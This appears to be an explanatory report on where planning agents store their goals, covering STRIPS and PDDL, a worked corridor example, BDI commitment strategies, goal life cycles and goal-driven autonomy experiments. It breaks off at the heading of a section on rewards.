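# Explicit representation of goals in model-based planning agents

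## The parts of a planning agent and where its goal can sit

A model-based planning agent is a computer program that predicts what its actions would lead to and chooses among the predicted futures. Route finders, chess programs and many robots work this way. The agent needs a goal to make that choice, and designers have put goals in different places. In some agents the goal is a line in a file that anyone can read. In others it is a number the agent receives after every action, or a tendency that training has produced somewhere in a neural network, where observers can only guess at it from the agent's behaviour. Where the goal sits matters to anyone who wants to know what the agent is pursuing, or to change it.

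### Models, planners and policies

A state is a description of the situation at one moment, complete enough for the problem at hand. An action is something the agent can do in a state. The transition model takes a state and an action and predicts the next state or, where chance plays a part, the probability of each possible next state. The planner searches or samples the predicted futures and returns actions. Among the things planning needs to represent, Arakawa (2020), in *Planning with Brain-inspired AI*, lists goals separately from the current situation, the available actions and the results of those actions.

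"World model" is a broader and looser term. Here it means an agent's whole internal model of its environment, which always includes a transition model and sometimes also predicts what the agent will see, what reward it will get or what counts as success. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, complains that the term is applied to learned simulators, video generators and systems that predict actions along with observations. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, note that the reward function is technically part of the model too, but they set it aside because a single extra number is usually easy to learn. Two systems can therefore both have a "world model" even if only one of them models reward or what counts as success.

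In reinforcement learning, a program learns to accumulate numerical rewards, with or without a model that predicts what its actions will cause. Moerland and colleagues distinguish the two cases by what they call reversible access. An agent with a model can use it to try any action in any state, in any order, and can return to the same state to try another. A model-free agent has to continue from the state its last action led to. It therefore stores a solution for every situation it might meet, either as a policy (a rule that maps situations to actions) or as a value function (an estimate of the total future reward from a state). A pure planner stores a solution only for the neighbourhood of the current state and often discards it after use. Some systems do both, such as the board-game program AlphaZero, which searches ahead using the known rules of the game and also trains a policy and value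 function that cover all positions.

In Zhu's notation, the goal enters through the policy. The action follows a policy π(aₜ | hₜ, g), which depends on the task g and on the history hₜ of what the agent has seen and done. The next state follows a distribution p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, e), which depends on the present state, the action and the environment e, but not on g. Zhu leaves g out by assuming that, once the action is fixed, the environment responds in the same way whatever the action was for. For example, a wet floor is equally slippery whether a robot is fetching tea or mopping. Zhu allows for exceptions, since a task description can carry information about the surroundings, as when a robot learns that there is a spill from an instruction to mop it up.

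### The classical planning problem

In its simplest textbook form, a planning problem is a tuple (S, A, T, s₀, G), where S is the set of states, A the set of actions, T the transition function, s₀ the start state and G a condition on states. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from s₀ to a state that meets G, and a goal test is a function that checks whether a given state meets G. Only G specifies what anyone wants. *Argument Schemes and Dialogue for Explainable Planning* (Mahesar and Parsons, 2021) defines its state-transition system independently of any goal. The system consists of states, actions and a function for computing the next state, and its definition is complete before the paper introduces a goal.

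The arrangement goes back to STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, a program for a robot that moved about and pushed boxes. *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) defines a problem by an initial "world model", a set of operators and a goal condition. The "world model" is a list of logical formulas that describe one situation, which this report calls a state. The planner uses the operators to predict the effects of actions. Each operator has a precondition, a list of formulas to delete and a list to add. For example, to push a box from m to n, the robot and the box must both be at m. When STRIPS applies this operator, it deletes those two facts and adds that both are at n.

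The goal is a formula in the same language. "Get Boxes B and C to Location a" becomes AT(B, a) ∧ AT(C, a). A goal formula usually does not pick out a single state. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), the technical note that preceded the paper, expresses "push a box to place b" as the claim that some object is a box and is at b, so any box at b satisfies the goal.

STRIPS first uses a theorem prover to try to derive the goal from the formulas that describe the current state. If the proof succeeds, STRIPS stops. If it fails, STRIPS treats the unfinished proof as the "difference" between the current state and the goal, and looks for an operator whose effects would let the proof continue. That operator's precondition becomes a subgoal. For example, suppose the robot is at a and the goal is ATR(b), meaning the robot is at b. The proof fails, but the operator goto(m, b) would complete it. This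 operator requires ATR(m), which the prover can establish by setting m to a. STRIPS then applies goto(a, b) and tries the original proof again, which now succeeds.

Theorem proving happens only within a state, and a separate search moves between states. Fikes and Nilsson separated the two for speed, because an earlier system by Green had combined them in one very large proof. The side effect that matters more here is an identifiable step at which the program checks whether a state satisfies its goal.

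PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, took the separation further. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues designed it (*PDDL*, 1998) so that competing planners could attempt the same problems. A PDDL domain defines the predicates, the possible actions and their effects, which the designers call the "physics". A PDDL problem gives an initial situation and a goal. The designers deliberately left out "advice", meaning hints about which actions suit which goals, though they expected almost every planner to need some.

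The running example has three actions: move a briefcase, put something in it, and take something out. A dictionary and a briefcase containing a paycheck start at home. The goal is to have the briefcase and dictionary at the office and the paycheck still at home, which takes three actions, removing the paycheck, inserting the dictionary and moving the briefcase. If the goal instead requires the paycheck to be at the office too, two actions are enough, and the domain does not change. UMBC's *PDDL*, a set of university course slides, describes this as the normal way of working, in which the domain file corresponds to the transition system and is reused with different problem files. Most planners enforce the convention of keeping the domain and problem in separate files, but the standard does not require it, according to the guide *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*.

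Even PDDL does not fully separate goals from physics. A domain may include safety constraints, which the manual defines as background goals. These are preferences about outcomes, but they sit in the domain with the physics. One of the manual's examples forbids a software robot to delete files that have no backup on tape. The robot does not have to back up the files, but it must either avoid creating new violations or repair them by the end of the plan.

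A PDDL problem can also state its goal as an abstract action to carry out, such as transporting a load by train. This is a procedural goal. A declarative goal gives a condition to make true without specifying how.

### A corridor with a key and a door

One example is a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4. The agent starts in cell 2 and can step left or right. A key lies in cell 0, and the agent picks it up on arrival. The door is at cell 4, which the agent can enter only with the key. If the agent tries to step into a wall, or into the door without the key, it stays where it is. A state consists of the agent's cell number and whether it has the key. Eight such states are reachable, so the transition model fits in a small table.

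| State | After a step left | After a step right |
|---|---|---|
| cell 1, no key | cell 0, key | cell 2, no key |
| cell 2, no key (start) | cell 1, no key | cell 3, no key |
| cell 3, no key | cell 2, no key | cell 3, no key |
| cell 0, key | cell 0, key | cell 1, key |
| cell 1, key | cell 0, key | cell 2, key |
| cell 2, key | cell 1, key | cell 3, key |
| cell 3, key | cell 2, key | cell 4, key |
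| cell 4, key | cell 3, key | cell 4, key |

The goal "hold the key" takes two actions, both to the left. The goal "stand at the door" takes six, two left to fetch the key and then four right. A planner that searches all one-step futures from the start, then all two-step futures, and so on, satisfies the first goal at the second layer and the second goal at the sixth, in the last of the eight states it uncovers. The planner uses the same table and search procedure for both goals.

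There are 2⁶ = 64 different sequences of six steps. Thirty-one of them leave the agent with the key, and one leaves the agent at the door. All sixteen entries in the table have the same form, so the entry that leads to the door looks just like the one that leads back to cell 1. Someone who had the table but no goal could work out where each of the 64 sequences ends, but would have no reason to prefer any of them. Human readers who have seen other puzzles with keys and doors will suspect that the agent is meant to reach the door, but the table does not contain that information.

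A transition model describes what can happen but doesn't determine what the agent should do, so a planner with only actions and transitions needs another source of direction. Outside code might call the planner with the instruction "get to cell 4" and stop it on arrival. The goal is then explicit, but it is in the calling script, so whether the agent has an explicit goal depends on whether the script counts as part of the agent. A reward might give one point for reaching the door. The agent might have learned action preferences in training, such as a tendency to go left without the key and right with it. Or it might follow an exploration rule, such as preferring the states it has visited least, which would eventually bring it to the door without treating the door as special.

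*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of turn-based games without instructions, tests this gap. It lists modelling, goal-setting and planning as distinct abilities, and the player is "never told the objective". *Memento 3* (2026), which describes a system that plays these games, writes each level as a tuple in which T gives the next state and a separate set G contains the states that complete the level. An agent can learn much of T by moving about, since every move supplies an example, but it gets a positive example of G only when it completes a level.

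### Four tests of explicitness

An explicit goal is stored in a part of the agent that someone can read, check against the world and replace without changing the transition model or the planner. If no separate part of the agent encodes a goal, but an observer can attribute one to the agent's behaviour, the goal is implicit. Four tests determine whether a goal is explicit, and an agent can pass some and fail others.

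The first test is whether a person can read the goal. The goal line of a PDDL problem passes, since anyone who knows the notation can understand it. *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents* (Kaelbling and Rosenschein, 1990) describes a system that can fail. Its programming language, Gapps, has a compiler that takes a top-level goal and a set of rules for reducing goals to simpler ones, and produces a circuit that turns perceptions into actions. The designer wrote the goal down, but the finished circuit need not contain that statement. Kaelbling and Rosenschein call such a goal static. In their view it is "nothing more than a specification", and attributing it to the agent is "somewhat superfluous".

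The agent, or someone watching it, should also be able to check whether a state satisfies the goal. STRIPS allows this through its theorem prover. *Tycho* (2026), another system for the ARC-AGI-3 games, allows it through a world model written in Python, in which one function advances the state and another classifies it as ongoing, level complete or game over. The survey *Planning in BDI agents* describes a class of agent programming languages that lack this check. (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention, a design that keeps separate records of what the agent takes to be true, what it wants and what it has decided to do.) Agents in this class run a predefined plan and assume they have achieved the goal once it finishes. If someone removes the key from the corridor before such an agent arrives, its six steps end in cell 3, in front of a closed door, and it still records a success.

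The corridor planner passes the replacement test, because "hold the key" can replace "stand at the door" without any change to the table or the search. A controller with two rules, "without the key, step left" and "with the key, step right", makes the same six moves from the start and ends at the same door. But it contains no description of the door, and to make it stop once it has the key, someone has to rewrite the rules that produce its behaviour.

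The last test is whether the agent can store the goal without acting on it. In STRIPS, every node of the search tree pairs a state with a list of goals. New subgoals go to the front of the list, and the main goal stays at the back until the planner reaches it. STRIPS therefore passes, with the slight qualification that the stored goal is the reason for the subgoals. A goal fails this test if it exists only as an event that launches a plan, because the plan runs when the event arrives and the agent has no goal to store for later.

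Outward behaviour cannot settle any of these tests. Kaelbling and Rosenschein make the point with a short piece of algebra. Let f′(g, i) be an agent whose actions depend on its current goals g and its information i. The agent must derive g from i and whatever static goals g₀ the designer built in. So there is always a one-argument function f(i) = f′(extract(i, g₀), i) that produces the same actions and has no slot for goals. They recommend the two-argument version because it is easier for the designer to think about. An outsider who only watches cannot distinguish the two versions. They differ when someone tries to change g directly, which is possible only in the two-argument version.

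Explicitness comes in degrees. The philosophical paper *Explicitness with psychological ground* treats it as a continuous dimension but still requires the information to be structured in a certain way. For example, a policy that takes a goal as an input passes the reading and replacement tests but may contain no procedure for telling whether it has reached that goal. Agents also differ in how much work it takes to extract the information.

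*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transition model can be extracted from the choices of a sufficiently capable agent. The agent receives a goal and returns actions, and the theorem does not assume that it contains a model. Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals or an either-or combination of such sequences. If the agent achieves every such goal with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability, its choices alone determine each transition probability P of the environment with an error of at most √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). For a transition with probability 0.5, a δ of 0.1 and sequences of up to 101 sub-goals, the error is at most about 0.075.

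The method recovers an agent's world model by giving the agent either-or goals and observing which half it pursues, since a competent agent pursues the half it is more likely to achieve. This recovers nothing useful from an agent that is competent only at goals for the next step. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and agents that act partly at random, although the recovered model is worse for the latter.

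So a "model-free" agent can hold all the information in a transition model without having an identifiable component that contains it. Goals can be implicit in the same way. Richens and colleagues compare their result with two older operations: planning, which derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning, which derives a goal from a policy and a world model. An implicit goal may therefore be recoverable, but recovering it requires a model of the environment and some inference, whereas a reader can find the goal in a PDDL file directly.

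### Testing, revising and suppressing a goal

Testing a goal means running the goal test on a state, either the actual state or one predicted by the transition model. A planner constantly tests predicted states but may never test the actual one. Revising a goal means changing the stored condition, for instance from "stand at the door" to "hold the key". Suppressing a goal means keeping it stored but preventing it from guiding action. An agent with a low battery might suppress the door goal, go and recharge, and then resume the goal. If it had deleted the goal, someone would have had to supply it again. Some agents also commit to goals, which restricts when they may drop them.

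Writers on planning sometimes call a goal a hypothesis, by which they mean one of two things. The first is a goal hypothesis, a revisable guess about what counts as success that evidence can contradict. *OPINE-World* (2026), another system for the ARC-AGI-3 games, gives an example from a simplified level, where the candidate goal is that some door is unlocked and the player is standing at it. The system writes this as a function that returns 1 for states that fit the description and 0 for all others, and keeps the function only if it agrees with the recorded rewards. An agent in the corridor might guess that success means holding the key. It would have the key after two steps, and if the level then carried on as before, the guess would be wrong.

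The other meaning is an assumption that success will occur. The agent already has its goal, and it assumes for the sake of calculation that it will be at the door after six steps, then works out which actions are probable given that assumption. If it starts by treating left and right as equally likely at every step, each of the 64 possible sequences has a probability of 1/64. Once it assumes arrival at the door, the sequence of two lefts and four rights has a probability of 1 and the other 63 have a probability of 0. The agent uses the assumption only to find actions, so observation can't refute it. If the agent carries out the six steps and does not arrive, it has learned something about its transition model or its own movements, but nothing about whether the door was the right place to go.

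## Agents that test, suspend and drop their goals

The corridor planner takes a goal, returns a plan and stops. An agent that works for hours must also deal with changes in the world while it carries out its plan. Someone may take the key, prop the door open or decide that the agent no longer needs to go there. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents have rules for when to keep, suspend or drop a goal after such events.

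### Intentions as commitments

The design of BDI agents comes from the work of the philosopher Michael Bratman, whose 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* treats intention as distinct from belief and desire. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, illustrates the idea with a person who has to feed a family for a weekend. Once this person intends to cook pasta on Saturday, they start thinking about buying ingredients at the grocery store and can ignore music stores. The plan is partial, since it includes buying cheese but doesn't specify how many grams. In Bratman's view, people need intentions because they cannot weigh every option all the time. An intention lets them consider only the options that fit what they have already decided.

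Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack turned this account into a design for an artificial agent, called IRMA (Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture). An IRMA agent first filters out the options that conflict with its current plans, then deliberates about the rest.

*Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) defines commitment by the conditions under which an agent can drop a goal. An agent with a persistent goal keeps it until it believes that it has achieved the goal or that the goal is impossible. Cohen and Levesque call an agent fanatically committed if it can drop the goal only for these two reasons. An agent with a relativized commitment can also drop the goal under a stated condition, such as "the owner no longer wants this". Here, an agent "believes" a statement if the statement follows from the agent's records of how things are, and those records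 may be wrong.

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, gave intentions a logic of their own. They picture the future as a tree, in which the branches from a given moment are the courses of action open to the agent. Something is *optional* if it is true on at least one path through the tree and *inevitable* if it is true on all of them. With ◇ for "eventually" and U for "until", their rule for a blindly committed agent is

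INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) ⊃ inevitable (INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U BEL(φ)).

If the agent intends that φ will come about, it keeps that intention until it believes φ. The other two strategies add a second condition for dropping the intention. A single-minded agent keeps the intention until it believes φ or no longer believes that φ is possible (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ)). An open-minded agent keeps it until it believes φ or no longer has φ as a goal (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ)).

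Suppose the corridor agent intends to reach the door and something changes on the way.

| What the agent learns | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is already at the door | drops the intention | drops the intention | drops the intention |
| The key is gone and the door will stay shut | keeps trying | drops the intention | drops the intention |
| The owner has cancelled the errand, but the door is still reachable | keeps going | keeps going | drops the intention if it gives up the goal |

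The open-minded agent stops in the second case because Rao and Georgeff allow an agent to have a goal only if it believes the goal is achievable. The third case matters most to someone who wants to stop an agent, because a single-minded agent can have a readable goal and still pursue it after its owner has lost interest.

Rao and Georgeff also assume that no agent keeps an intention forever. A blindly committed agent can drop an intention only when it believes it has succeeded, so under this assumption it will eventually believe it has succeeded, whether or not it has. Rao and Georgeff prove this as a theorem and point out that the proof does not depend on the agent doing anything intentionally. To prove that the agent actually succeeds, they have to assume that its beliefs are true, which they concede is difficult for real agents.

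Rao and Georgeff's logic also separates goals from predictions. An agent can consistently intend to have a tooth filled and believe that a filling always hurts, without intending the pain. They contrast this with Cohen and Levesque's system, in which an agent has to adopt as goals certain facts that it believes to be inevitable. Without the distinction, an observer could not tell what the agent is trying to achieve from what it merely expects.

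An agent risks dropping an achievable goal if it wrongly believes the goal is impossible. *Dynamic Interactions Between Goals and Beliefs* describes agents that adopt goals on request and drop those they believe to be impossible. They may readopt a dropped goal if they later believe they were mistaken, but only if there is still a record of the request.

### How often to reconsider

The commitment rules specify what ends an intention, but an agent also has to decide when to check for better options. If it checks constantly, its intentions save it no deliberation. IRMA uses a "filter override", a quick test that lets some conflicting options through to deliberation. As Cariani points out, the override has to take less computation than deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate every time. It also has to be an imperfect guide to what deliberation would choose, since a perfect one would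 make deliberation unnecessary.

Pollack and Marc Ringuette tested these ideas in Tileworld, a simulated grid in which an agent pushes tiles into holes for points while new holes keep appearing. In one version, which Cariani sets out, the agent deliberates by scoring each hole h as

LV(h) = score(h) / (dist(a, h) + Σ 2·dist(h, tᵢ)),

where a is the agent's position and the sum runs over the tiles needed to fill the hole. The override is simpler. It reopens deliberation if the new hole is worth more than v points above the current one, where v is a number the designer sets.

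Suppose the agent is heading for a 12-point hole that is four steps away and needs one tile, which lies one step from the hole. Its score is 12 / (4 + 2) = 2. A 15-point hole then appears eleven steps away, with its tile two steps from it. If v is 2, the three extra points trigger the override and the agent deliberates. The new hole scores only 15 / (11 + 4) = 1, so the agent keeps its original intention. If v were 5, it would not have considered the new hole.

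David Kinny and Georgeff used a variant of Tileworld to compare agents that reconsidered their plans at fixed intervals. "Cautious" agents reconsidered at every clock tick, and "bold" agents only after finishing what they were doing. (Cariani prefers "stubborn" to "bold", since changing one's plans can be bold too.) The best degree of commitment depended on how fast the world changed. Bold agents did better when it changed slowly, because they wasted no time on deliberation, and cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

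Cariani objects that the passage of time is a poor reason to reconsider and that counting points works only in Tileworld. An agent that needs to reach a certain total quickly might do well to choose a small hole next to it, which a rule based on points alone would filter out. Cariani's own rule uses what the agent already knows about the features that make an option desirable, such as value and distance. Each feature has its own threshold, and the agent reconsiders when an option improves on any one of them by enough to pass it. The rule is general and takes little computation, but Cariani offers it as a proposal, with a worked example, and calls for simulations to compare it with the alternatives.

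### Goals with and without a success condition

All of these rules assume that the agent can tell whether it has achieved its goal, which many BDI programs cannot do. Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues (2002) observe in *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems* that the main BDI platforms of the time treated goals as events that trigger plans. The designers did this to avoid lengthy deliberation in environments that change quickly. But without a description of the goal to check, such a platform cannot follow the commitment strategies it is supposed to implement.

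Winikoff and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hungry cat that knows there is food on a table. It plans to jump onto a chair and from there to the table. When it is on the chair, someone moves the chair too far from the table for the cat to make the jump. The cat makes a new plan to jump to a shelf, walk along it and leap down to the table. On the shelf it finds some other food, so it abandons the rest of the plan and eats.

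A cat that stored only the procedure "jump, walk, leap" would walk past the food on the shelf and continue to the table, because no step in the procedure involves food. If the person had moved the food instead of the chair, this cat would reach an empty table and count that as success, like the corridor agent in front of its closed door. A cat that stored the condition "I am where food is" would notice that it was still hungry and had more to do.

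Their remedy is a construct with both aspects, written Goal(s, P, f), which means "achieve s using the plans P, and fail if f becomes true". For the cat, s means there is food at its location, P is a set of plans for finding and reaching food, and f means there is no food anywhere. If s or f is true at the start, the agent does nothing. If either becomes true while a plan is running, the agent aborts the plan. If the plan finishes and neither is true, the agent tries again, perhaps with another plan. A plan can therefore succeed or fail without the goal doing the same.

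Changing f gives the agent a different commitment strategy. To make the agent stop when s is impossible, the designer can use that condition as f. Winikoff and colleagues call this "open minded", although by Rao and Georgeff's 1991 definitions it is single-minded commitment. The construct makes the stopping conditions explicit, but the designer still has to choose them well, because a bad f can keep the agent trying forever. If the food is in a sealed tin, for example, f is false because food exists and s stays false because the cat cannot get to it, so the cat never stops trying.

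Representing goals as conditions also lets an agent compare them. Winikoff and colleagues require an agent's goals to be consistent, so a cat that wants to eat on the table and on the shelf at the same time should detect the conflict and keep the more important goal. GOAL, another agent language, allows both p and not-p as goals, since the agent might achieve one now and the other later. An agent whose goals are only names for procedures cannot detect either conflict.

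Hierarchical task network (HTN) planners are procedural by design. The planner receives a task, such as "get to the door", rather than a goal condition, and may have no goal state. It also receives a library of methods for breaking tasks into smaller ones. One method might turn "get to the door" into "fetch the key" and "walk to the last cell". Other methods break these down until only basic actions remain, here two steps left and four steps right. An HTN planner accepts only action sequences that its methods can generate, whereas a STRIPS planner accepts any sequence that makes the goal true.

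The methods contain expert advice, which shortens the search, and they can express requirements that no final state captures, such as visiting every room on a patrol. The planner can still simulate states to check whether each action is possible. But if the door has moved to the other end of the corridor and the methods haven't been updated, the planner will return a valid decomposition of "get to the door" that ends at a wall. A designer can restore the goal test by adding a condition to the task and checking it after the last action.

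An agent can break a goal into parts and still record what each part is for. *Computational Logic Foundations of KGP Agents* (Kakas, Mancarella and colleagues, 2008) describes agents built from knowledge, goals and a plan (KGP), which store each top-level goal as the root of a tree and the current plan for it as the leaves. In one example, a travelling businessman's software assistant has to obtain a plane ticket to Denver and a US visa. The visa application requires an address in the United States, so the assistant arranges a hotel. The tree records that the booking is for the visa application. If the businessman no longer needs a visa, someone reading the tree can see which steps have become unnecessary. KGP agents have one operation for revising top-level goals and another for revising the trees, and they can check whether an action worked by looking for its expected effects.

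### The life cycle of a goal

An agent with several goals cannot always act on all of them, so designers give each goal a status. *An operational semantics for the goal life-cycle in BDI agents* defines a set of states and the operations that move a goal between them. The main ones work roughly as follows, although their names vary between systems.

| Status | What the agent does | What brings the goal there |
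|---|---|---|
| Pending | stores the goal but runs no plan for it | the agent adopts the goal, from a request or in response to an event |
| Active | runs a plan for the goal | the agent selects the goal and nothing more important conflicts with it |
| Suspended | keeps the goal but stops working on it | a more urgent goal or a missing resource gets in the way |
| Aborted | stops the plan partway, ends the goal and tidies up if necessary | the agent decides to abandon the goal while a plan is running |
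| Dropped | removes the goal | the goal succeeds, becomes impossible or loses its reason |

This life cycle suits achievement goals, which end once the agent reaches a certain state. A maintenance goal, such as keeping the battery charged, doesn't end that way. The agent watches the battery level, acts when it runs low, then goes back to watching. Such goals therefore need another status, often called waiting.

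Suspension is the most delicate operation because the world keeps changing while the goal is suspended. Suppose the corridor agent has picked up the key and then suspends the door goal to recharge. If someone takes the key while the agent is charging, the rest of its old plan, four steps right, no longer works. If the owner cancels the errand, the agent should not resume the goal. A careful agent therefore returns a suspended goal to pending and compares it with its other goals before resuming it. Yorke-Smith, Harland and colleagues define suspending, resuming and aborting for both goals and plans, using the same abstract language in which Winikoff and colleagues wrote Goal(s, P, f).

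*Goal Reasoning* (Cox and Muñoz-Avila, 2013) collects workshop papers on agents that formulate, select and manage their own goals. In one paper, Robert Bobrow and colleagues describe a simulated car that hits a patch of ice while turning a corner. When the driver program has only its route goal, it detects that the car is not turning enough and turns the wheel further, which is normally the right response, but on the ice the car slides into a building.

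In a second run the program also compares what happens with what it expected. When the car loses traction, the program suspends the route goal and pursues its background safety goals instead. It steers in the direction of the slide and brakes until it has control again. The car misses the turn and stops beyond the ice. The program then resumes the route goal, finds that its old route no longer works and plans a new one. It also adds ice to its list of road hazards and drives round the next patch.

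The program could return to its destination because it had only suppressed the route goal. Bobrow and colleagues present this as a demonstration of a design that divides goals very simply into foreground and background, so it does not show how often the method would succeed on other roads.

### Goal-driven autonomy and Harvester World

The driver program chose between goals that its designers had given it. In *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010) present an agent designed to form new goals as well. The agent, ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events), combines a planner with components for monitoring, explanation and goal management. They call the general scheme goal-driven autonomy.

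The planner returns a sequence of actions and the states it expects after each one. After every action, the agent checks for a discrepancy between the expected and the observed state. If it finds one, it looks for an explanation, which may change its model of the environment. It then generates any new goals that make sense given the explanation, ranks old and new goals together, and decides which to pursue. For example, a unit that is bringing resources home in a strategy game might take unexpected damage. The agent could infer that a hidden enemy caused it, form the goal of placing a defender nearby, and pursue that goal before continuing home. Weber, Mateas and Jhala, in *Applying Goal-Driven Autonomy to StarCraft*, used the same scheme in another strategy game to separate the choice of goals from their execution.

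*Goal-Driven Autonomy for Responding to Unexpected Events in Strategy Simulations* (Klenk, Molineaux and Aha, 2012) compared an agent that had a goal reasoner with two that did not. One of these planned once in advance, and the other replanned whenever necessary but always for its original goal. The tests used a navy training simulation and three scenarios in the game Battle of Survival: gathering resources, escorting a unit past hidden enemies, and exploring when some paths are blocked. The agent with a goal reasoner did better in all three game scenarios. Klenk and colleagues took this as support for treating goal reasoning as a function separate from planning.

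Paredes and Ruml (2017), in *Goal Reasoning as Multilevel Planning*, offered another explanation, that the comparison planners were too weak. A planner that accounted for what it could not observe might do as well without a goal reasoner. To test this, they built Harvester World, a grid in which a harvester collects food and brings it to a base. The harvester detects food only in its own cell and an enemy only within one cell. Each delivery adds 50 points, each move subtracts 1, moving a defender subtracts 1 per cell, and sharing a cell with the enemy subtracts 10.

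Their planner uses hindsight optimization. Before each move, it samples several complete worlds that fit what the agent knows, filling in the hidden food and enemies at random. For each possible action, it finds the best plan that could follow in each sampled world and averages the results. It then takes the action with the best average, observes what happens and starts again. A known flaw is that even unlimited sampling does not guarantee the best action, because the planner makes each plan as if the agent could see the whole sampled world.

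The first experiment was a single run of 10 steps on a strip of 10 cells, with 10 sampled worlds and a planning horizon of 20 steps. The harvester set out for food at position 7, discovered other food at position 4 and took that food back to the base. In the second experiment, Paredes and Ruml ran 10 maps for 100 steps each, with 10 samples and a horizon of 10. In the case they describe, the harvester took the defender along before seeing the enemy, because enemies in some of the sampled worlds made this worthwhile. They report similar behaviour on the other maps. The third experiment was one run with two pieces of food, one of them unreachable. The harvester tried to get to the unreachable piece, discovered two obstacles and went for the other piece of food.

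These twelve runs show that an agent can switch between aims without a component for switching them. Paredes and Ruml did not run a goal reasoner in Harvester World and reported no scores to compare, so we don't know whether such an agent does as well as one with a goal reasoner. The first experiment is also an easy test, because the harvester automatically picks up food in any cell it enters if it is carrying none. By the time it had discovered the food at position 4, it was already loaded and had nothing to gain by going on to position 7.

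To speed up the search, Paredes and Ruml restricted the planner to a few large actions, such as "move the harvester to the known food" and "move the harvester to the base". These look very much like a short list of candidate goals written by the designers. The planner also knew the rule by which the enemy moved. However, goal-driven autonomy depends on designers too. McKenney and Ruml, in *General Purpose Planning Algorithms In Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, object that ARTUE is complex and relies on hard-coded information about goals. They propose hindsight optimization for a navy problem with an unknown number of invisible submarines and an inaccurate model of how they behave.

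Paredes and Ruml accept that the scenarios require goal reasoning and deny only that it needs a separate component. The runs support them on this point. Klenk and colleagues had shown that reconsidering goals is better than keeping the first one, but not where in the program the reconsidering has to happen. Paredes and Ruml also doubt that a single planner could cope with problems on the scale that emergency responders face. They suggest using several planners at different levels, where an action in the high-level plan becomes a goal for the planner below.

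A person can read and correct the goals of a goal-driven autonomy agent much more easily than those of the Harvester World planner. In a goal-driven autonomy agent, "place a defender nearby" is an entry in a list, stored with the discrepancy that prompted it, and a person could delete it. The Harvester World planner recalculates its next move at every step and keeps no lasting record that it is going for the food at position 7. When it gives up the unreachable food, no stored goal changes from active to dropped. Paredes and Ruml can match parts of their planner to the stages of the goal life cycle, with sampling as goal formulation and the best plan as goal selection, but this is an observer's description. To make the harvester leave a particular piece of food alone, someone would have to change the rewards, the available actions or the model.

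### Does choosing a goal end deliberation?

An agent that reconsiders everything at every step has no intentions in Bratman's sense. O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues (2014) propose in *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* that people do not work this way. In their model, the brain alternates between two phases. During goal selection, it carefully weighs the costs and benefits of possible goals. Once it has engaged a goal, it mainly values progress towards that goal, and each bit of progress releases dopamine, a chemical involved in reward and learning.

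This would explain why people deliberate over which film to watch but seldom walk out of a bad one. In the model, a goal links an outcome that matters to the person, a way of perceiving progress towards it and a plan of action. O'Reilly and colleagues criticise their earlier models for being unable to detect when they had achieved a subgoal, because they did not measure their distance from any goal and only repeated actions that had led to reward.

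The engaged phase resembles single-minded commitment, except that a persistent lack of progress leads people to re-evaluate, and they usually change their plan before they give up the goal. Meanwhile, the brain keeps a more balanced account of effort and reward in the background, which affects the next selection. O'Reilly and colleagues motivate much of this with everyday anecdotes, including one about sorting a child's Lego, and test a first version of the model on a simple foraging task. The model is a detailed hypothesis that fits some familiar behaviour, but the simulation shows only that the mechanism can run.

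*Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026), a conference abstract, draws on reinforcement learning to argue against Bratman. Bratman holds that forming an intention ends deliberation about what to do and turns the agent's attention from ends to means. The abstract defines planning as using a model of the environment to simulate the outcomes of future decisions. Agents that plan this way choose by simulating series of actions and the outcomes they lead to, so they deliberate while they plan and consider means and ends together.

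The evidence comes from experiments in which a first choice affects which options are available at a second stage. Suppose button A leads to room X with a probability of 0.7 and to room Y otherwise, while button B reverses these probabilities. If room X gives a reward of 10 and room Y gives nothing, A is worth 7 and B is worth 3. If the reward then moves to room Y, someone who plans with a model will switch to B without learning by trial and error that A has become worse. People's choices in such tasks often reflect both the probabilities and the second-stage rewards, which suggests that they evaluate a goal by simulating how they would reach it.

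Bratman's defenders can accept all of that, because the experiments concern how people arrive at a choice and Bratman's claim is about what happens afterwards. A choice between two buttons takes effect at once, so there is no long interval in which an intention could persist or give way to further deliberation. The paper's abstract also uses "planning" to mean the simulation that leads to a choice, whereas Bratman's use of the word includes filling in the details of a choice already made. An agent could simulate ends and means together, settle on a course of action and then stop comparing it with the alternatives.

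The best reply is that agents have intentions because deliberation takes a lot of computation. O'Reilly and colleagues similarly say that projecting actions forward "becomes intractable surprisingly quickly". Cariani also accepts the converse, that an agent with unlimited computing power for its task would not need to separate filtering from deliberation. The dispute therefore depends partly on how much computation simulation takes in a given case. A harvester with eight possible actions per step has 8¹⁰ (about 1.07 billion) possible 10-step sequences, which is why Paredes and Ruml gave their planner large actions such as "move to the food".

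The 2026 abstract allows for something similar by grouping fine-grained movements into "options", so that an agent can simulate getting a drink without simulating every angle of its arm. In reinforcement learning, an option has its own rule for when to stop, and an agent that follows the option until that rule applies does not reconsider at every step. This is a small commitment of the kind Bratman described, although it may last only for a brief action such as picking up a glass.

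## Goals as rewards, values and target states

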